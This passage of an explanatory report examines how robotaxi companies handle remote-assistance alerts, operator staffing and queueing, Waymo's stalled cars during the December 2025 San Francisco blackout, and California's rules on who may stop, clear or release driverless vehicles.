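The rate of one alarm per ten minutes is based on how long a plant operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. Remote assistance tasks can be much shorter or longer. If an agent answers routine requests in 30 seconds each, one every ten minutes would leave the agent idle 95% of the time, but a collision with an injured passenger could occupy someone for an hour. The IChemE Safety Centre itself advises other industries to recalibrate the targets.

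Most alerts can also be false even when the rate is low. The invented fleet's 102 alerts a day would meet EEMUA's limit of 144 for a single operator, although only two of them are real. A fleet therefore needs to track the share of alerts that lead to action as well as the number each operator receives.

Another difference is that a refinery's equipment changes slowly, while a robotaxi company may multiply its fleet within a year or two. If Waymo grew from 4,000 cars to 20,000 and each car raised alerts at the same rate, the number of alerts would rise fivefold. An alert that was merely irritating in a pilot service could then come too often for the control centre to handle.

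The measure of flooding transfers well to vehicle fleets, even if the threshold of ten does not, because an average alert rate would hide an hour like the one during the San Francisco power cut, when staff most need to find the important alerts.

### Designing alerts that people act on

Designers should rank alerts by both the consequence of a problem and the time left to prevent it. A car stopped on a railway crossing should come before one that has had a minor collision and already pulled over. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more conspicuous as a situation becomes more urgent. The plant data suggest that if far more than 5% of alerts in any ranking are in the top class, designers have probably put too many there.

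When several alerts share a cause, the operator should get one alert with a count. The IChemE Safety Centre says poor planning commonly results in separate, equally ranked alarms for a cause and its effects. Software should group alerts by cause rather than location, because if it grouped them by location, a single entry for 40 stopped cars could hide an alert about a passenger who has collapsed in one of them.

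Each alert should also state what the operator has to do. In the industrial definition, an alarm indicates a problem that requires action. If a designer cannot name an action for the operator to take, the event should be logged instead of triggering an alert. "Possible collision: check the cabin and speak to the passenger" is more useful than a fault code, and it lets a later reviewer compare what the operator did with the instruction.

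An unanswered alert should pass to a second named person after a set time, and then to a supervisor. Sending it to everyone would give each person more alerts to deal with and let them assume that someone else had taken it. Operators also need a way to silence an alert they are already handling. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a kind of snooze button that brings the alert back if the situation meets further criteria, unlike the fishing crew's alarm, which stayed off once it was switched off. The case for passing alerts to another person rests more on reasoning than on trials, but a company could test it by planting alerts and measuring how long each goes unanswered.

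Companies should regularly review alerts that never lead to action. They can replay the past month's records with a proposed change, as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests for plants, and count how many alerts would disappear and whether any real ones would be lost. Briefly delaying an alert is often enough to remove unnecessary ones. About a third of the conflict alerts in the 2007 air traffic data ended so quickly that the controller must have already acted or the problem must have resolved itself. A ten-second delay would do little harm for an open door, but would be a poor choice for smoke in the cabin.

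A record of only false alarms does not by itself justify deleting an alert. If an alert has sounded 300 times without once being real, its long-run rate of real alarms could still be as high as 1%, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. With that record, the company can reasonably remove an alert for a dirty seat, but it should keep one for a fire and improve the detector.

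### Asleep in the back seat

Companies can also pass false alerts on to outsiders. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days.

Waymo's staff checked these alerts before forwarding them. Remote assistants speak to the passenger through the car's speakers and look at the cabin cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company protocols often require a 911 call. An assistant repeatedly tried to rouse one Los Angeles rider, Ditto Kasendar, who woke to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

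The alert correctly indicated that a passenger was not responding, but there was no emergency. The remote staff had no reliable way to find this out because, unlike a taxi driver, they could not shake the passenger's shoulder. PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket*, a Hungarian account of the same reporting, notes that remote staff often cannot tell whether a passenger is asleep, drunk or seriously ill.

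Given that uncertainty, calling an ambulance is defensible, because a wasted trip does far less harm than an untreated overdose. Calling lets Waymo avoid the risk of leaving a dying passenger in its car, but the city has to supply the crew each time the passenger turns out to be asleep. A company that doesn't pay for its false alerts has less reason to reduce them. Emergency crews have to assume the worst, so they cannot give these calls lower priority.

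The same procedure could also be too slow for a real emergency. Someone whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes, and Kasendar waited almost an hour. A company could split the alert, calling 911 at once for a passenger with signs of a medical emergency and sending its own field crew to one who is clearly breathing normally. It would first have to confirm that staff watching a cabin camera at night can tell whether a passenger in a winter coat is breathing normally.

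## How many vehicles can one operator support?

Every alert and request takes up some of an operator's time, so the number of vehicles one person can support depends on how often each vehicle needs help, how long that help takes and how many vehicles need it at once. The vehicle-to-operator ratios that companies publish give little information about these factors.

### What the published ratios count

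In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. This overstates each agent's load, because part of the fleet is always charging or parked. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles an hour. If they averaged 15 mph, including stops, about 1,600 were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. If they averaged 20 mph, the figure was 17 per agent. More cars are on the road on busy evenings. The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team.

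Waymo withheld the ratio as a trade secret in its letter to Markey, although the same letter gives the number of agents and the size of the fleet. Waymo's representatives again declined to give the ratio at a hearing in San Francisco in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day, and figures broken down that way would be far more informative than a worldwide average.

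Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put it at 3,500 vehicles in June, with more than 500,000 paid trips a week. By October, Waymo had 4,000 cars. With 70 agents, that would be 57 cars per agent, but it has probably hired more people too.

Pony AI's technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, told investors in the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the company was on track for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. Lou did not say whether the company's figure covered the whole fleet or only the cars in service. Pony AI's assistants also have a broader job than Waymo's agents, because Waymo has a separate team for riders. Wong, in *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, describes Pony AI assistants who remind passengers to fasten their seat belts and call them about lost earphones.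 An assistant with 30 of these cars could easily be busier than a Waymo agent with 43.

Wong also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry has six vehicles per remote worker now and will have 26 by 2035. Pony AI's claimed ratio for 2025 is already higher than the 2035 forecast, but one figure might count only workers on duty and the other all workers employed. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so Waymo would need about 290 employees to keep 70 agents on duty, or one employee for every ten cars.

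According to Human Progress, a website about technological and social progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. Baidu has not published its ratio, which would be hard to compare with Waymo's anyway. When one of Baidu's Apollo Go cars needs help, a remote driver in Wuhan takes over, according to the law centre Stanford CIS, and a person can drive only one car at a time. Besides Waymo, six companies answered US Senator Ed Markey's questions, and none of them gave a ratio.

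### Fan-out

Researchers who study teams of robots call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it:

fan-out = 1 + (time a vehicle runs unaided ÷ time each interaction takes)

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 3,000 cars on the road. Each car drives for two hours between requests that need an answer, and an agent takes 40 seconds to answer each one, close to the times the DLR participants needed. The fan-out is 1 + 7,200 ÷ 40 = 181. The 1 is the car the agent is helping, and the other 180 drive unaided. By this measure, 17 agents could support the whole fleet.

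The formula is sensitive to small delays. If agents need another 20 seconds to close one request and take in the next scene, the fan-out falls to 121. The formula also doesn't account for accuracy, so an agent who answers in 20 seconds instead of 40 has a fan-out of 361 even if half the answers are wrong.

Fan-out also divides the total work by the number of people, as if each car sent its request just as an agent finished with the previous one. But several cars will sometimes request help within the same few seconds, and the formula doesn't measure how long some of them will have to wait.

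### Following more vehicles at once

An agent in a common pool sees one request at a time, regardless of fleet size. The number of vehicles matters more for people who have to follow particular ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that their drone pilots could supervise five to ten drones effectively, but that with more they merely reacted to problems. Ten seems high, because the pilots' awareness of individual drones had already fallen sharply at that number.

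Remote assistance agents normally work by reacting to problems, so a limit of ten does not carry over to robotaxis. The limit becomes relevant when many cars have trouble at once and someone must keep track of them all. Wong describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025 that made Pony AI's cars pull over. For several hours, an operator whom Wong calls Yu Fei moved from car to car on her screens, checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside. Each check was simple, but she also had to remember which cars she had dealt with and which passengers were still anxious.

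Neither account measures how often operators make mistakes as the number of vehicles rises, so staffing models deal mainly with waiting time, which is easier to calculate.

### How long a request waits

Call centres have long used a formula called Erlang C to estimate how many staff they need, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes its use for remote operators. The formula takes the rate of requests, the average time an agent spends on each one and the number of agents. It then gives the probability that a request has to wait and the average wait. It assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate.

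The invented fleet sends about 1,500 requests an hour that need an answer. At 40 seconds each, they keep an average of 17 agents busy. The formula gives these results:

| Agents on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | 91% | 109 seconds |
| 18 | 93% | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 4 seconds |
| 25 | 67% | 4% | 0.2 seconds |
| 70 | 24% | Almost none | Almost none |

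With the 17 agents calculated from fan-out, cars would wait almost two minutes on average, but three more agents would nearly eliminate the wait. Keeping agents busy all the time is therefore a poor choice for a company, because it saves a few salaries but leaves cars standing in traffic.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, a 2021 paper, models a team supervising automated cars as they appear at motorway on-ramps, to find the smallest team that keeps the risk of a shortage below a limit the company chooses. If the invented company accepted that 5% of requests would have to wait, it would need 25 agents.

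In both models, one large pool works better than several small ones, because when one place is busy, another is usually quiet. If the same 1,500 requests were split equally among four cities, each with its own team, each team would need nine agents to meet the 5% limit, or 36 in total. Waymo's separate certificates for each type of request partly divide its common pool, because an idle agent without the right certificate cannot take a waiting request.

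### When the requests have one cause

A power cut, a storm or a faulty software update can make hundreds of cars request help at the same time. The waits in the table assume independent requests, so they don't apply in these cases. Caixin Global's *Chinese robotaxi firms race to cut costs* (2026) reports that nearly 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan on one day in March.

Suppose that a power cut makes each car in the invented fleet ask for help every 20 minutes instead of every two hours. Requests rise to 9,000 an hour. The 70 agents can answer 6,300 an hour, so the backlog grows by 2,700 an hour. After 30 minutes, 1,350 requests are waiting, and a new one joins a queue of about 13 minutes:

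1,350 ÷ 6,300 ≈ 0.21 hours ≈ 13 minutes

Five minutes into the surge, the wait would be only about two minutes, which a supervisor might mistake for an ordinary busy spell. If requests fell back to 1,500 an hour after the first half hour, the agents would need another 17 minutes to clear the backlog.

The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at 9,000 an hour, but a waiting car does not send new ones, so 13 minutes is too high for this fleet. The queue would stop growing once about 900 cars, nearly a third of the fleet, were standing still, because the remaining 2,100 would send 6,300 requests an hour, as many as the agents can answer. A new request would then wait about eight minutes.

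Requests that resolve themselves can prevent this. If 30% of the 9,000 resolved themselves before an agent opened them, the agents could keep up with the rest. A longer wait helps a little, because it gives a delivery truck, for example, more time to move.

Agents' workload can also rise because cars resolve fewer requests on their own. For example, if a fleet normally sends 7,500 requests an hour and the cars resolve 80% of them alone, agents handle the other 1,500. If every car had to wait for a reply, agents would face all 7,500, which is more than they could handle, even though the number of requests had not changed. This can happen to Waymo's fleet when cars ask for confirmation at dark traffic signals.

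Staffing estimates are higher in models that allow for such surges. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) used data on New York taxis and on the test cars of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, to estimate how many remote operators a driverless taxi fleet needs when requests arrive in batches. With 1,000 vehicles, the largest batches it considered required at most one operator per vehicle. An ordinary taxi fleet also has one driver per vehicle, so at that ratio a robotaxi company would not reduce its staffing.

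*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* considers a far larger emergency. It uses the researcher Goodall's estimate that the United States would need 19,072 remote drivers if automated systems did all the driving. If 147,000 requests arrived at once, each remote driver would face nearly eight. Answering eight questions at 40 seconds each would take about five minutes, but driving eight cars remotely could take far longer.

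### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that it detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., it began returning cars to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. The surge in confirmation requests that left cars standing at junctions began at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

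Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during that day's blackout. The fleet may therefore have handled most of them smoothly, but the failures were conspicuous. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Transport Topics (2025) reports that one rider, stuck in a stationary car, tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then got out and walked.

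Staff had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of them. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure of 1,593 is the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

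Waymo's hotline for first responders also failed. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told the March hearing that her staff had called it 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road. A blackout creates work for the people who answer such calls, support riders and fetch stranded cars, but a ratio of vehicles to remote agents does not count them.

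At first, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the control centre. Waymo instead blamed the backlog of confirmation requests. It had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. The company initially refused to disclose how many cars had stalled. State officials questioned it about the stalls at a conference in January (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), and it released the count three weeks later.

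Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing assistance at once, and thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. Waymo's own explanation largely supports his first criticism. Waymo knew its cars might ask for help at dark signals, so it could have predicted a surge of requests when hundreds of signals went dark. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, made a similar point when she told Axios that "California loses power all the time."

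Whether Waymo acted too late depends on when the problems with its cars started, and the accounts conflict. Carroll said they began almost immediately after the city lost power. Waymo says they began at about 5 p.m. At the hearing, it blamed part of the delay on PG&E's optimistic forecasts of when power would return. It also said it had not cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. An hourly count of the 1,593 stops would do much to settle the question, but Waymo has published only the total.

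The published numbers also don't show why the agents fell so far behind. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 40-second answer, the work would have taken 78 hours, about a tenth of the working time 70 agents have between noon and 11 p.m. The requests may have come in a short burst, taken much longer than 40 seconds or gone to the few agents with the right certificate. Cars may also have sent repeated requests without getting through the junction.

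Another possible cause is poor handling of the queue. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry often lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests once they exceed capacity. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If an agent tells the third car in a row to proceed while the first is still waiting, the third car still cannot move and may soon send another request. Software that treats each car separately cannot identify which answer would free the most vehicles. Waymo told the hearing that it has since created a form of triage for operational problems.

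### More staff or fewer requests

To keep up with 9,000 requests an hour, the invented company would need at least 100 agents, 30 more than it has on duty. On a normal day, 83 of the 100 would be idle. A cheaper approach is to train reviewers, instructors and managers to answer the most common requests and call on them in a surge. They would have to start within minutes, before the queue grows long, and stay certified for a task they seldom perform. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that it can deploy additional agents when needed, but not how quickly. Spare staff are especially valuable when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong, or when each car needs a different answer.

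Most cars need the same instruction in a blackout, so Waymo has focused on sending it to all of them at once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, as saying that the company can now alert the fleet to a regional outage so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. This would prevent most of the surge in requests while taking almost no staff time. It is a much larger improvement than grouping similar alerts on a screen, which helps a supervisor recognise the cause but leaves each car waiting.

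A shared answer also spreads a mistake to every car that receives it. During the San Francisco blackout, police directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could have been wrong. The instruction should therefore cover only the question the cars share, and a car that detects an officer in the road should still be able to ask an agent. If an earthquake cut off both power and the mobile network, neither a shared answer nor extra agents would help, and the cars would already need to be programmed to respond correctly.

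Waymo could also have its cars ask for fewer confirmations at all times. In the invented surge, 30% fewer requests would stop the backlog from growing, and a deeper cut would shrink it. But it is hard to tell which requests are unnecessary. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars cope well with dark signals, but Waymo has not published how many of those crossings involved an agent. If agents hardly ever changed the car's decision, Waymo could safely drop many of the requests, but if they stopped even a few cars from driving into cross traffic, fewer confirmations would mean more crashes.

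According to its letter to Markey, Zoox can instead make fewer robotaxis available when its agents are busy. A rise in workload is enough to trigger this, so Zoox does not need to recognise the cause, which could be a blackout, a parade or a software fault. The approach works best when workload builds up gradually, because a company that stops accepting new rides must still finish its current trips.

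In a sudden surge, the company has to take cars off the road faster. If it waited, the queue in the invented fleet would level off with about 900 cars standing still. Withdrawing 900 cars at the start lets the agents keep up with the rest, and the 900 can wait in car parks and side streets instead of in the middle of junctions. Withdrawal is easiest while agents still have time to reply, because cars on their way to a depot may need help crossing more dark signals. Waymo also had to deal with power cuts at some of its own facilities that day.

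Early withdrawal deprives riders of a way to get home, whether the alarm is false or real, and in a real emergency trains may also have stopped, as they did in San Francisco. A company could limit the disruption by refusing new trips first and then parking empty cars, while letting current passengers finish their journeys. It could tie each step to a measured wait, such as 30 seconds for refusing trips and two minutes for parking empty cars, so that nobody has to argue about the decision while the queue grows.

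Companies can rehearse such plans. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should also demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. In a useful drill, several hundred real or simulated cars would send requests for help within a few minutes, some would lose their connection, and the fire department would call the hotline at the same time. The company could then publish how long the last car and the last caller waited. A city would learn more from those times than from the number of vehicles per agent.

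## Who has the authority to stop a vehicle or a fleet?

A plan to take hundreds of cars off the road early in a blackout works only if someone on duty has the authority to order it. When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, California's law on clearing robotaxis from emergencies had not yet taken effect. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later, but Lurie's texts continued for three hours. Suspending service prevents new trips, but someone still has to move each car that is blocking a junction.

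### Who can stop what

| Who | What they can see | How fast they can act | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ADS | What its sensors detect | A fraction of a second | Drive outside its operational design domain |
| Passenger | The cabin and the street nearby | Seconds to ask, longer for the car to find a place | Drive the car |
| Remote operator | Video and data from one car | Seconds, once connected | Move a car during a traffic stop unless an officer directs it |
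| Senior incident team | The same, plus reports from police and riders | Seconds to minutes | The same as a remote operator |
| Police and firefighters at the scene | The surroundings, but not what the car will do next | Up to 30 seconds to reach remote staff | Close an area without setting a duration |
| The company | The whole fleet, but little of each street | Minutes to hours; in the blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests for help surged | Send cars into an area that officials have closed |
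| State regulator | Reports that are hours or weeks old | At once for an imminent hazard, otherwise after notice | Restrict driving in other states |

The limits in the last column come mainly from California's rules. People who can see a danger clearly often cannot control the car directly. A firefighter who sees a hose lying across the road usually cannot brake the car, and a remote operator who can stop it may not know the hose is there.

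A passenger may be the first to notice smoke in the cabin or a flooded street ahead. Robotaxis usually have a button that asks the car to pull over and lets the ADS choose where. This is sensible because a passenger seldom knows what is coming up behind the car. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, one of two sets of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle. To test a driverless passenger service, a company must certify that passengers can talk to remote staff if something goes wrong, but it does not have to certify that the car has a stop button.

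The same rules require every remote assistant and remote driver to be able to immobilize a vehicle, and to bring it to a controlled stop "in its current travel path" and keep it there while its automation does nothing. Such a stop is a command, and therefore a remote intervention, unlike the advice Waymo says its agents give. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the requirement to commercial services.

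An operator who has the command available may not be able to use it on every car. Tesla's operators, for example, cannot connect to a car at will. If an operator hears from a colleague that a car is heading towards a fire, someone has to give them access to that car before they can connect to it.

Germany's technical supervisor has a similar role and, according to Shi and colleagues, can deactivate a vehicle but need not watch it continuously. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor releases or suggests, and may refuse one that would put someone at risk. Letting the vehicle refuse deactivation would make no sense, since a misjudgement by its software may be the reason the supervisor needs to deactivate it.

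### California's emergency rules

In California, AB 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024, overlaps with new rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. Some of the DMV's rules applied immediately, but the main emergency duties under both the statute and the rules took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies certify under the DMV's rules when they apply for a permit or change one, while the statute binds every company that already has a permit.

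A company must staff a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless cars are on public roads, and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets a nearby official reach a person within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. Neither text limits how long the stop itself may take, and an officer who gets through in 20 seconds may still have to explain which of three identical cars is blocking an ambulance.

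The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires the person who answers the telephone to have situation awareness of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads". No one could literally do this at a company with thousands of cars, given that experienced pilots lost track of individual drones in a fleet of ten. The DMV's version requires awareness of "the autonomous vehicle", which an operator can get by opening that car's video.

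Responders can also move some cars themselves. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules, lists access to manual override systems among the requirements. Under the adopted text, the company must give police and firefighters access and training only if a vehicle has such a system. The provision does not cover ambulance crews, who have to go through remote staff, although a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin.

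The statute exempts goods vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from the voice link and override access requirements, but still requires the telephone line. A police officer beside a stopped driverless truck may therefore have to find a telephone number before speaking to anyone about it.

Some of these requirements could face a legal challenge. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech argues that federal law may override California's voice-device requirement because NHTSA already regulates vehicle design.

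### Clearing an area

Police officers, firefighters and dispatchers can send a company an emergency geofencing message telling it to keep its cars out of a place, which they identify by address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the direction, and neither the statute nor the rules set a deadline for the last car to leave the area. The DMV's announcement describes the result more strongly than the law does, stating that cars already inside must leave, that no more may enter, and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

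On 4 July, three days after the duties took effect, robotaxis were again stuck in San Francisco's traffic. Gazetteer SF's *Take Me Waymo, I'm Home* reports that some Waymo cars had to be towed because their batteries had run out, while others held up traffic for blocks. Waymo said that unplanned road closures had contributed and that it had worked closely with the city's emergency centre. A car with a flat battery, or one boxed in by other traffic, cannot leave an area even when there is a direction to do so.

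Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that a separate rule will penalize companies for blockages that last more than 30 minutes. That gives companies a reason to keep recovery crews nearby, but half an hour is far too long for an ambulance to wait.

Other governments are taking similar steps. Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed a federal bill in July with a 24-hour hotline and the same two-minute limit, according to *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) by GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require emergency response plans. Also in July, NHTSA warned companies to keep their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning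 To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

### When a regulator restricts a fleet

Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that in 2023 the agency needed Cruise's agreement to halve the company's fleet. The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet, operate for shorter hours, use fewer types of road or put a person in each car.

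The DMV must normally give 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit and 30 days' notice for a commercial one. It can act immediately against an imminent hazard, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. A company can request a hearing, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime.

The DMV used this power on 11 November, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The cars could still use other streets. In May, seven of the company's cars had driven between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to GrowSF, and Waymo had temporarily kept its cars off freeways.

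Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States on 17 November, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). California had no power to order a nationwide stop, but Waymo had good reason to make one because it uses similar software across states.

The order came about six months after the May incidents, so a regulator is a poor safeguard against a fault that has just appeared. But it can stop a company that disagrees. The DMV could also restrict one type of road instead of ending the whole service, which would have been harder to justify.

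### How sure must someone be before stopping a car?

Someone who might order a stop has to compare the harm from stopping needlessly with the harm from stopping too late. The stop is worthwhile if:

chance that the danger is real > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a late stop)

In the invented figures below, one unit is the cost of needlessly stopping one car, and a serious crash costs 1,000 units.

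| Decision | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a late stop | Stop if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one car that may be about to cause a serious crash | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Stop 1,000 cars because one of them may cause a crash | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Stop 1,000 cars because a shared fault may cause 20 crashes | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |

An operator should stop a single car on slight suspicion but not halt a fleet over a problem that may affect only one car. A suspected shared fault justifies halting the fleet long before anyone is certain of it.

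A fleet-wide halt also does more harm than stopping the same number of cars separately, because the stopped cars block one another and the emergency services, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. If a needless halt had consequences as bad as one serious crash, its figure in the last row would double to 2,000 units and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

### Should one person be able to stop a fleet?

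Requiring operators to confirm a stop for a single car has little benefit. At 25 mph, the car travels 11 metres for every second the operator spends confirming, and an operator who stops a car by mistake can usually release it within seconds. A mistaken stop is much more dangerous on a freeway, so the control for stopping in the lane should be separate from the control for pulling over.

For a whole fleet, a second person's approval is worth the delay in all but extreme cases. Suppose that 1,600 cars are on the road and that a second person takes 30 seconds to approve a halt. The cars drive for another 13 vehicle-hours in that time:

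1,600 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 13

If the fault causes a serious crash every 1,000 vehicle-hours, the delay adds about a 1.3% chance of a crash. That small added risk is worth accepting to prevent one confused or malicious employee from stopping cars all over a city. But if the fault causes a crash every 50 vehicle-hours, the delay adds about 0.27 crashes on average, and one person should be able to act alone.

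A company can avoid much of this dilemma by dividing a halt into steps. The supervisor on duty could refuse new trips, close a type of road or send empty cars to car parks without anyone else's approval, because these steps do little harm if the supervisor is wrong. Halting every car where it is would require two people to agree. The second person has to be on shift, because a 30-second delay would become a long one if the company had to reach an executive who was asleep or on a plane.

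California's geofencing rules already let one person outside a company redirect part of its fleet. The statute sets no maximum size for a geofenced area and gives the company no procedure for contesting a geofencing message before it must comply. A dispatcher who enters the wrong coordinates could therefore close a busy district to the company's vehicles. Companies could reduce this risk by showing the dispatcher the area on a map and asking for confirmation, as long as they still comply within two minutes.

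### Who may release the vehicle afterwards?

A car that stopped because its software was uncertain can often continue once the software or an agent has resolved the question. Shi and colleagues explain, however, that after a minimal-risk manoeuvre in Germany, the technical supervisor must investigate what triggered the manoeuvre and whether it was necessary, and document the result, before the vehicle leaves that state. This takes time, but it prevents an operator from repeatedly restarting a vehicle with a faulty sensor.

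At a traffic stop in California, remote staff may not move the car until an officer directs it. A permit restriction lasts until the DMV is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

A geofenced area, by contrast, reopens automatically. A draft that the California DMV was still revising in January 2026 would have kept an area closed until the agency that closed it authorized travel again (California DMV, 2026). San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that clearing each geofencing message would take up dispatchers' time and noted that under the statute a message lapses unless an official extends it. The DMV changed its definition to match the statute, as it explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

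Automatic expiry suits area closures because dispatchers may forget to reopen an area, and cars that return too early can still detect a fire engine in the road. Automatic expiry would be dangerous for a car that a firefighter has told to stay still while someone works underneath it. That car should wait for a clear release from a person at the scene, however long it takes.

Responders also need to know whether a stopped car might drive away. SFMTA criticised the DMV for dropping a proposed external indicator that would have shown when a vehicle was going to remain stopped. The final rules require only a light inside the cabin to show that the automation is on. A firefighter in front of the car may not be able to see that light, and it doesn't show whether the car is about to move, because the automation can also be on when the car is going to stay stopped.

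### What happens when two authorities disagree?

It is safest to let either the automated driving system (ADS) or the remote operator stop a car, but to require both to approve before it moves. Companies already apply half of this rule when they let the ADS reject an unsafe path. The other half is that the ADS must not override an operator's stop just because the road looks clear.

Officials can also give conflicting orders. Suppose a police officer is holding a robotaxi at a traffic stop when a fire dispatcher closes the street around it. The company must direct its fleet to leave the area, but its remote staff are not allowed to move this car unless an officer tells them to. The car should stay, so the software has to give a hold on one car priority over a direction to the fleet.

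If a firefighter wants the car to stay still and a police officer wants it moved, California's rules give neither of them priority. The remote operator should keep the car stationary, connect the two if possible and ask who is in command of the incident. The operator should normally follow someone beside the car over someone on the telephone, because the person beside it can see who would be hit if it moved. One exception is a car on a railway crossing, where waiting for agreement may be the most dangerous choice.

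### Forged and stolen stop commands

Any method of stopping a car quickly can be misused. Someone trying to block a street could impersonate a dispatcher on the telephone, send a false geofencing message or steal an operator's password. To get a commercial permit in California, a company must certify that its vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". These defenses protect the car's software but do little to stop a caller from persuading a real operator to send a genuine command.

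The law allows officials to send geofencing messages by "commonly available communication methods", which helps a small fire department without special equipment but makes messages easier to fake. When officials say they want to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days to give them the information they need. It could use that time to agree with them on codes and a callback number to verify messages. A 30-second call during an emergency would still leave 90 seconds to direct the fleet.

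How carefully a command should be checked depends on the harm a false one could do. If a caller reports that a car is about to hit somebody, the operator should stop the car first and check the caller's identity afterwards. The operator should check first if the request is to halt hundreds of cars. Requests to release a stopped car also need checking first, because a forged one could set the car moving while a firefighter is underneath. If an operator's account suddenly stops far more cars than usual, the company's software can freeze the account and alert a supervisor.

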